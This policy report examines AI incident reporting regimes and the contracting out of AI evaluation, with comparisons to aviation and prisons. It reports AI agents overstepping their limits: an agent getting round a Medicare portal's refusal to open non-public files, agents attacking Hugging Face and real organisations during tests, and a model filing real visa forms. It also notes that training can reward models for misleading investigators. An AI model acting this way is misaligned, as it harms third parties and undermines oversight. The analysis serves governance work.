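Even the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI published its own report and let METR investigate. GovAI says the outside investigations of this summer's incidents produced useful lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

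Officials also have to decide what kind of failure a report describes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue", because OpenAI had told them to score as well as possible on a hacking test and had given them the tools. She blamed a badly designed task and people's poor understanding of the limits of containment. An investigator who agreed would spend more time on the test's design and less on the model's motives.

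### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an Australian Medicare statistics portal refused some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent got round the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent also used three other government sites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared to be normal.

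OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review of its models' behaviour begun after the Hugging Face attack. It might have taken longer to find the incident without that attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a general public inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

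The whole delay was 84 days. OpenAI hasn't given the exact date in August, so the split between detection and notification is a range:

84 days = 44 to 74 days to detect + 10 to 40 days to notify

A rule that gave companies 72 hours from discovery to report an incident would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days, but at least 44 days of delay would have remained. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its own investigation first, a delay that staged reports are meant to prevent.

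A reporting deadline also applies only if the law covers the event, and none of the laws in the table would probably have required a report of the Medicare incident. It injured nobody, disrupted no critical service and exposed no personal details that anyone has found. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

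The government wasn't ready either. Officials seem not to have noticed the access themselves in almost three months. Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. To respond, the government had to assemble a taskforce. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with the forensic work.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

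The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review with five other bodies, including the signals directorate and the Australian AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November 2026.

He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but Recommendation 3 says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". That wording comes from the official page, as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on the specialist site Bot Mutiny. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation and the proposed regulator in 2027.

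Recommendation 4 covers near misses as well as incidents. Under it, officials would look for ways to protect companies that report promptly, using Australia's "Limited Use" rules as a model. Those rules restrict how the government can use information that a company shares during a cyberattack, so that asking for help doesn't give the government grounds to prosecute the company.

Under Recommendation 8, by contrast, the Attorney-General's Department is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI rules and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

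These two recommendations will be hard to combine. A company that finds a serious failure will ask its lawyers whether reporting it makes prosecution more or less likely. If the protection is vague and the offence is clear, the lawyers will advise the company to say as little as possible.

The government hasn't released the review's findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the review found Australia's cybersecurity protections to be "really good". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when an agent entered a portal and, as far as anyone has said, didn't set off an alarm. The findings may explain this, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

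In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston, asked where the people who will test models and investigate incidents are "in the plan". His organisation represents technology workers. The published recommendations and ministers' statements don't contain an answer.

### Who reads the reports

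An intake officer needs to know which details are missing from a report and whom to warn. A triage officer has to distinguish urgent failures from those that are only interesting. Neither needs a doctorate, but whoever is on duty in either role must be able to reach a technical expert quickly.

Four AI developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, according to the TechRadar columnist, who puts the real total at more than 80. His company sells protection against such incidents, so his count may be on the high side. If Cal OES received 80 reports in four months, the two people proposed for all its SB 53 work would have at most:

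2 people × 80 working days ÷ 80 reports = 2 working days per report

That is enough time to read a report, call the company and pass on a warning, but not to reconstruct what an agent did over several days. Most of the 80 wouldn't meet California's threshold, so the current workload is probably far smaller, but a law that covered near misses could overwhelm an office of this size.

Investigators face technical problems that more staff won't solve. An AI model can behave differently under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this as one finding of a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Ordinary security monitoring may also miss a change in a model's behaviour. An agent can use several connected services at once, so disconnecting one machine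 may not stop it.

Good records can help investigators. NIST plans to look at what AI developers should log and how to preserve it as evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until there is guidance on logging, investigators have to work with whatever records the company kept. NIST is also considering separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm that AI systems cause by themselves.

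The records may also belong to several companies. For example, the developer of an open model can't see what the model does on other people's computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue that New York should collect reports from across the supply chain, including from businesses that deploy agents. They also warn that training can reward a model for misleading investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. If they are right, an agent's own account of an incident is poor evidence, and the logs of the system it entered are much better evidence.

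### Washington's demand for disclosure

The American response sped up after Anthropic reported that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

In early October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Stan quotes the force's warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". UA.News found no mention of how officials would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report an incident.

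At its first formal meeting, the force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk (2026) quotes his reason: "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." Clayton's remark is good evidence that the October demand is not legally binding, because the government would not still be considering mandatory reporting if it had already imposed it.

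On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by planting commands in a web page that the agent reads.

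The definition doesn't require an injury or even an outside victim. Under it, the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare access and the visa applications all look like control incidents, but SB 53 doesn't clearly cover any of them. UK AISI's own runaway test in July would also meet the definition.

Under the voluntary practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA, companies should limit what agents can reach, plant "canaries" (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays), preserve evidence, and check that their controls work before restarting. They should meet any legal reporting duties and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible. CAISSI would be a sensible place to analyse the reports, but its careers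 page listed no vacancies two weeks before the practices came out.

On 3 December, the White House and AI companies set milestones for their September accord. Those listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover external auditors, internal controls and board committees, but not incident reports.

In early December 2026, the binding American reporting duties come from SB 53 and older laws on investors and personal data. Duties in New York and Illinois follow in January. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may still answer a White House demand that no court could enforce, since the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in June. But this pressure is uneven, because officials can press a company that is out of favour and overlook the same failure to answer by a company they favour.

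### GovAI's proposals

GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and EU law. Two would extend companies' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would probably have covered both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare access, if the definition of an incident no longer depended on injury.

Three proposed changes would help investigators. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would be easier to trace to the companies running them. Hugging Face could contain an attacking agent without knowing whose it was, but a smaller victim may need to reach the developer at once to have the agent switched off.

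GovAI also wants governments to try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. Under its last proposal, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check that they fixed it, and the industry would hear what they learned.

Existing laws neglect that last step most. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. With such records, a tester in London could check in an afternoon whether a failure in California had also happened in London. Different laws and definitions now make that comparison slow.

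The wider duty would produce many more reports. An agent that tries to access a system it isn't allowed to use, is blocked and gives up may have had a near miss, or may have done nothing unusual. If companies report every such event, two or three officials will spend their days reading these reports. Regulators could limit the workload by requiring a full report only for serious events and a monthly count, with a few examples, for the rest.

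### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

American aviation has separate systems for near misses and for accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach and had told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to the public database. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

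The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or change a rule, and parties suing for damages can't use its conclusions in court. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who work on its investigations under its direction. This gives a small agency expertise it couldn't afford to hire, but it also means that companies help investigate their own products.

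The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is closer to the AI laws because it makes reporting compulsory. Companies in sectors such as energy and finance will have 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial cyberattack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Most of these duties depend on a rule from CISA, which published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved the target to May 2026. Even if CISA meets that target, the rule will come about 50 months after the act was signed.

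| System | Volume | Staff | Time to finish | Use of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | About 100,000 reports a year | A contractor's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers | First reading within days | Safety alerts, research and a public database without names |
| NTSB | More than 1,000 aviation accidents a year, plus other transport accidents | About 400 | Usually one to two years | Public findings and recommendations |
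| CISA's reporting rule | About 210,000 reports expected by 2033, according to the 2024 draft | CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 | — | Warnings to other companies and help for victims |

The NTSB's two-year pace would be too slow for AI, because a developer may have replaced a model two or three times by the time the investigation ends. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations before it knows the full cause. An agency investigating AI incidents could partly solve the problem by doing the same.

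The 100,000 reports a year don't show how often pilots make mistakes, because reporting is voluntary and some people report more readily than others. The reports are most useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Governments should expect the same of AI incident reports, and shouldn't praise or blame a developer for its number of reports.

CISA's slow progress shows the risk of settling every detail before collecting any reports. Officials had to decide which companies the rule would cover, what counted as a substantial attack, and how the rule would fit with those of other agencies. California avoided much of this by putting a short definition in the statute, but that definition left out the incidents of 2026.

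### Learning and enforcement

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Developers, researchers and governments share information continually to learn and to prevent incidents, while an incident report is a formal notice to a public authority. The same facts can serve both purposes, but people describe them differently depending on who will read them.

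A useful incident report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court will disclose less. This is the main reason for keeping the work of learning from incidents separate from enforcement, and the FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that a promise of leniency from the enforcer may not be enough to secure full reports.

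There are still good arguments for having the same office receive AI incident reports and regulate the companies that file them. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report can identify the company that wrote it even without a name. Few officials can read an AI agent's logs, and splitting them between two offices may leave both with too few. A regulator that never sees the reports also can't tell when a company has had the same failure repeatedly.

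A pilot who reports a mistake risks a career and usually gained nothing by making it, whereas an AI developer may have gained months over a competitor by skipping a safeguard. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, argues that AI companies are almost too wealthy to fine and that the people in charge should face criminal liability.

The American cyber act offers a compromise. It requires companies to report incidents and lets CISA subpoena those that don't, but officials can't penalise a company based solely on its report. They can still do so if they find the evidence independently. An AI law could copy this by heavily penalising companies that fail to report and limiting how enforcers use honest reports.

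Under SB 53, a large developer that hides an incident can be fined up to $1 million if it is caught. Reporting the incident could lead to a lawsuit or a lost contract worth far more, so a company that cared only about money would often stay silent. New York's $3 million fine for later violations does little to change that. A fine that grew with each day of delay would give a company that missed the deadline a reason to still report.

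Governments could also collect reports from individuals. Pilots, controllers and mechanics, not airlines, write most of the aviation incident reports that NASA receives. An engineer who watched an AI agent bypass a safeguard may know details that the company's official notice leaves out, and is harder to identify among thousands of colleagues than the company is among its few competitors. The portals in California and the EU already accept such reports, but the people who receive them work for law enforcement authorities or share information with them.

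## Doing the work in-house or contracting it out

A government that can't hire enough technical staff can pay an outside organisation that already has them. It then has to judge whether the work is any good, which also takes technical staff, and it may find that the best contractors work for the AI developers too.

### Who pays, who sees the data and who can stop the work

Many arrangements mix public and private work. Under an American cooperative research and development agreement, a federal agency can share staff, equipment and data with a company but can't pay it. CAISI has such an agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models.

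The US Department of Energy uses a different mix for nuclear weapons research. It owns the laboratories, while contractors employ the scientists and run the sites. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943, but security and management failures led the department to open the contract to competition. When a consortium that included the university took over in 2006, the government kept the buildings and most of the staff stayed.

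| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants, as at UK AISI | Government | Government, within its agreement with the developer | Government, or a developer that withdraws its model |
| Secondees | Government, the home employer or both | The secondee, as far as the post allows | Government, the home employer or the secondee |
| Research agreement, as between CAISSI and Scale AI | Each side covers its own costs | Both, as they agree | Usually either side |
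| Paid contractor | Government | Contractor and government | Government, under the terms of the contract |
| Government-owned laboratory with a private operator | Government | Government and laboratory staff with clearance | Government, which can replace the operator |
| Licensed private auditor | Developer | Auditor, and the regulator where the law requires | Developer can change auditor; government can withdraw the licence |
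| Evaluator that the developer chooses | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Evaluator, as far as the developer allows | Developer |

The power to end an arrangement matters most when a test is going badly for the developer. A developer cannot dismiss civil servants at UK AISI, but it can stop giving the institute access to its models. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access, and the AI Act lets it appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

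### A model of when to contract out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the problem that no contract can describe everything a government wants. A prison contract can set the number of meals a day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover.

In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which usually harms quality, or on improving quality. A contractor can cut costs without asking and keeps the savings, while the public bears the loss of quality. The contractor has to negotiate with the government to get paid for an improvement that the contract doesn't mention, and the model assumes that the two split the gain equally.

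A public manager needs permission to cut costs or make improvements, so the government can weigh the harm of a cut before agreeing to it. But the manager receives at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government could carry it out with someone else, so the manager has less reason to look for savings or improvements.

The conditions below show how much effort each manager makes. Effort on cutting costs is e and effort on improving quality is i, each costing 1 per unit. The saving is c(e), the harm to quality is b(e), and the value of improvements after paying for them is β(i). The symbol λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the public manager. A prime, as in c′, means the increase from one more unit of effort.

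| | Stops cutting costs when | Stops improving quality when |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | β′ ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′) ÷ 2 = 1 | λβ′ ÷ 2 = 1 |

The contractor's condition omits the harm b′, so the contractor cuts too much. The public manager takes the harm into account but does too little of everything, because λ ÷ 2 is at most one-half.

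In a made-up example of the trade-off, savings are worth 20√e and improvements 20√i, in thousands of pounds, and λ is one-half. The table compares a service where each pound saved lowers the value of quality by 50p with one where it lowers it by 80p.

| | Savings | Quality lost | Quality gained | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, 50p lost per pound | 200 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 75 |
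| Public manager, 50p lost per pound | 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 7.8 | 54.7 |
| Contractor, 80p lost per pound | 200 | 160 | 100 | 125 | 15 |
| Public manager, 80p lost per pound | 10 | 8 | 50 | 6.5 | 45.5 |

In-house operation and contracting out come out equal at about 63p. If quality improvements weren't possible, in-house operation would be better from 43p upwards. If the public manager were also irreplaceable (λ = 1), it would be better from 33p.

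In-house operation is better when cost-cutting does serious damage that a contract can't prevent, and when either improvements matter little or public staff have good reasons to make them. Contracting is better when the damage is small or a contract can control it. In the model, contracting always costs less, but the quality can be better or worse than in-house.

The model assumes that officials want what is best for the public, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who don't. Politicians who take bribes will contract out too much, because a contract is worth more to the briber than a public job, while those who reward supporters with jobs will contract out too little.

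Their evidence comes mostly from prisons and is thin. One privately run prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over 15 months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently. A riot at a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey is more useful here, because it shows that even a well-written contract doesn't help a government that fails to check the work. The operator had broken its contract by not training guards properly, and the immigration service had done little to enforce it.

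Shleifer later argued that competition, reputation and non-profit suppliers all strengthen the case for private provision. Competition works best when buyers can judge quality. Parents can often judge a school, but patients may not notice that a hospital has left out a useful test. A government buying AI evaluations is more like the patient.

### Testing, chip tracking and incident reports

Contracting out AI testing carries a high risk of hidden losses in quality, because a poor evaluation can look as thorough as a good one. But testing also needs new ideas, because old tests become less useful as AI models improve, and contractors have a stronger incentive than government staff to develop new ones. When both the risk and the need for new ideas are high, the contracting model doesn't clearly favor either option.

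A government can get round this by dividing the work. Contractors can write test questions, because officials can review them before accepting them. An air force can similarly check a missile against its specification, which is partly why Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons. It is much harder to check whether someone tried hard enough to draw out an unreleased model's abilities, so public staff should do that part when a missed ability could be very dangerous. Good public testers are also hard to replace, which makes λ higher than usual, although pay limits keep them from gaining much from being hard to replace.

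Chip counting is easier to contract out, because officials can repeat some of the work. Suppose that a contractor reports 600 visits and invented 20 of them. If officials repeat a tenth of the visits, chosen at random, then:

chance of repeating at least one invented visit = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Officials still have to choose which customers to visit, often using secret intelligence, and decide what to do about the results. BIS has struggled with the second task, so paying contractors for more visits would have added to its backlog. Paying them for each closed file might have cleared the backlog, but it would also have rewarded careless work.

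Incident intake has the strongest case for staying in-house. It resembles foreign policy, which Hart and colleagues would keep inside government because nobody can list the tasks in advance. If a contractor ran the intake office, the government would have to renegotiate whenever a new kind of incident changed the work. Contracting it out would also save very little, since California has proposed only two positions. And a company that sells testing to developers shouldn't receive confidential accounts of failures at its clients' competitors.

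Contractors can still help if the government closely controls their work, as NASA does with the analysts who read pilots' reports. The independent investigations that GovAI wants may also need outside specialists. A government could keep a list of them and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company involved.

### What governments buy

CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI follows this division of work. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about ordinary-looking chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, FedScoop reports. Scale tested about 30 models. The typical model got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

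Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the company could easily repeat the exercise in other subjects but that government must make the policy decisions. The partnership began in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, more than twice as long as Britain's taskforce took to start testing unreleased models. The next benchmark may take less time, because the two sides now have a working method and they built the first while the centre was changing its leaders and its name.

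Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, an AI developer, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025. DualChem is useful only if developers can't train their models on its questions, so CAISSI should know exactly who at Scale can see them.

In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided into six lots. Five covered specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. METR, a non-profit evaluator, lists technical assistance to the office among its partnerships. It has also run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Because there are so few expert evaluators, the office will struggle to find ones with no relationship to the companies it supervises.

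Some states want developers to hire the experts instead. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to find and complain about, but it doesn't show that they can test a frontier model.

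At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would have required CAISSI to license the auditors. Under any of these schemes, if developers can choose their auditor, auditors have a reason to be lenient to win business. SB 813's protection from lawsuits would have made a lenient auditor even more valuable to developers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, tested a way to make auditors more reliable. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. An AI model's abilities are harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, but a regulator could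 still choose the auditor and collect the fee.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. OpenAI made a similar commitment, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its findings. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

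METR had much less access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, though reviewers who know a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start. The reviewers expected different terms for future work.

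SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it has too few staff and they are too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

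Amodei compared the pledge with bank supervision, in which examiners sometimes work inside the bank. American national banks also pay for their examiners, through fees to the regulator. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can penalise the bank. An AI developer's power to cancel its evaluation is therefore a bigger problem than the fact that it pays for it.

Payment still matters, and evaluators handle it differently. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't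 meet. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess. Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, could survive without Anthropic's fees, but the managers of the joint business might not want to lose them.

The difficulty is greater here than in the Hart model, where the buyer suffers if quality falls. A developer that buys a weak evaluation may suffer very little, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. The developer also gains if a weak evaluation lets it release a product sooner.

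### The Irregular test failures

The year's most damaging contracting failure happened at Irregular, the private company that tests models for developers. Irregular has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. During its cyber tests in spring 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. The tests were private work for the developers, so no government had to approve them.

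Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the company's account. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real internet domain, and its check for such matches missed it. The models had internet access, although they had been told they did not. A few attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

Anthropic shares the blame. It told Claude there was no internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the tests closely enough as they ran. Anthropic said it would fix the problems as if it were solely responsible.

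Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases, but they do show that a contractor can't rely on a model to notice the contractor's mistake.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found that six had reached outside organisations.

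| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic found |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Early August | Meta confirms its incident |
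| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were largely a supplier's mistake and that separate announcements made them look like four developers losing control of their models. Treating each announcement as a separate cause would have overestimated the number of causes, but looking only for new causes would have missed some of the victims. At least 85 days passed between the earliest incident and its discovery.

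In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Its later report still gave no total, and security experts criticized the omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A contractor has to protect its clients' secrets, and Irregular says it timed its report to respect their own disclosures, but no one represented the public's interest in a full count.

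Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A client can easily see whether the results arrive on time, but not whether the test network is sealed. Under the Hart model, contractors are expected to neglect this kind of quality, although there is no evidence that Irregular knowingly did so.

UK AISI, whose staff are public employees, had a similar failure in July and noticed it within days. However, its failure was much easier to spot, because about 8 per cent of its runs included unauthorised actions, while Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000. The two cases are a stronger argument for better monitoring everywhere than for favouring either kind of employer.

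Contracts could have limited the damage. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that buyers be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected their tests. The evaluator would need to record which version ran, what settings it used and who approved them. Governments could require any company that tests for them to keep the same records and to tell them about faults it finds in other clients' tests.

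### The case for each approach

The best argument for public testers is that they have a duty to the public and can use information about attackers that companies aren't allowed to see. The Associated Press points out that developers can also limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. Public testers can be effective, but being public isn't enough. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered but none from CAISI, a public body with much less money.

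Private evaluators can offer higher pay and hire people without checking their nationality or waiting for security clearance. They can also be more independent of politicians. In June, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and its review of Anthropic's report in October. If a country relied only on government testers, one political decision could stop all test results from being published.

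A mixed system protects against both problems, because blocking evaluation would require both a developer to shut out the private evaluators and a politician to silence the public ones. It also costs less than employing every specialist in-house. But the government still needs enough experts of its own to recognise bad work, and if it contracts out to save money, it will be tempted to cut them too. Few fields allow as direct a comparison as airport screening, where public and contracted staff do the same job, but there is evidence from aviation on how much expertise the overseer needs.

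### The FAA and Boeing

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed the engineers who act for the FAA on its aircraft. These engineers must protect the public's interest while Boeing decides their pay and promotion.

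Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals didn't know about the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees to whom the agency had delegated duties, or one for every 33. The House transportation committee's investigation also found a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these engineers individually and barred companies from interfering with them.

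The case doesn't prove that delegation is unsafe. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under the same general system, and a larger FAA staff might also have missed the danger. The clearest failure was that officials decided which work to delegate without understanding how the aircraft had changed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a developer gave a model new tools or trained it further after an auditor had approved it.

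If CAISSI had to license auditors, it would need to be told about such changes and be able to repeat some of the auditors' tests. Ten experts for this work would cost about $3.5 million a year, excluding computing, based on IFP's estimate of staff costs. That is about a third of the centre's annual appropriation, so it couldn't simply add this work to what it already does.

Oversight also has to include the ability to take work back. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors do it. It began returning part of the job to Boeing only in September 2025. The FAA could take over the work because it still employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft.

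## The US takeover of airport screening, 2001–2002

The US government had to hire more than 50,000 screeners in a year when it took over airport screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had no screening staff of its own, unlike the FAA, which had its own aircraft inspectors.

### Screening by the airlines' contractors

Before the September 11 attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and their bags, and most hired security companies to do it. The FAA set the rules and tested the screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony to the Senate nine days after the attacks, reports that few screeners stayed in the job for long. At 14 of the 19 largest airports, some companies paid new screeners $6 an hour or less. At one airport, screeners could start at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant there paid $7.

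Screener turnover at the 19 airports averaged 126 per cent in the year to April 1999, which implies an average stay of about nine and a half months. The highest rate at any of them was 416 per cent, which implies an average stay of less than three months. Of the 993 people trained at one airport over about a year, 142 still worked there at the end.

FAA agents tested screeners by carrying dangerous objects through checkpoints. Screeners missed 13 per cent of the objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. The government restricts the results for 1991 to 1999, so GAO could say only that detection kept getting worse and fell further when the tests were more like a real attack. Better screeners still might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules at the time allowed short knives on board.

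Private employment doesn't seem to have been the main problem. GAO had visited five countries with a good reputation for screening, and private companies did much of the work there too. But in most of these countries an airport or the government hired the company, and screeners generally had better pay and more training. Turnover was about 50 per cent or lower. In a joint test in 1998, one country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did, although GAO had no performance data for the other four.

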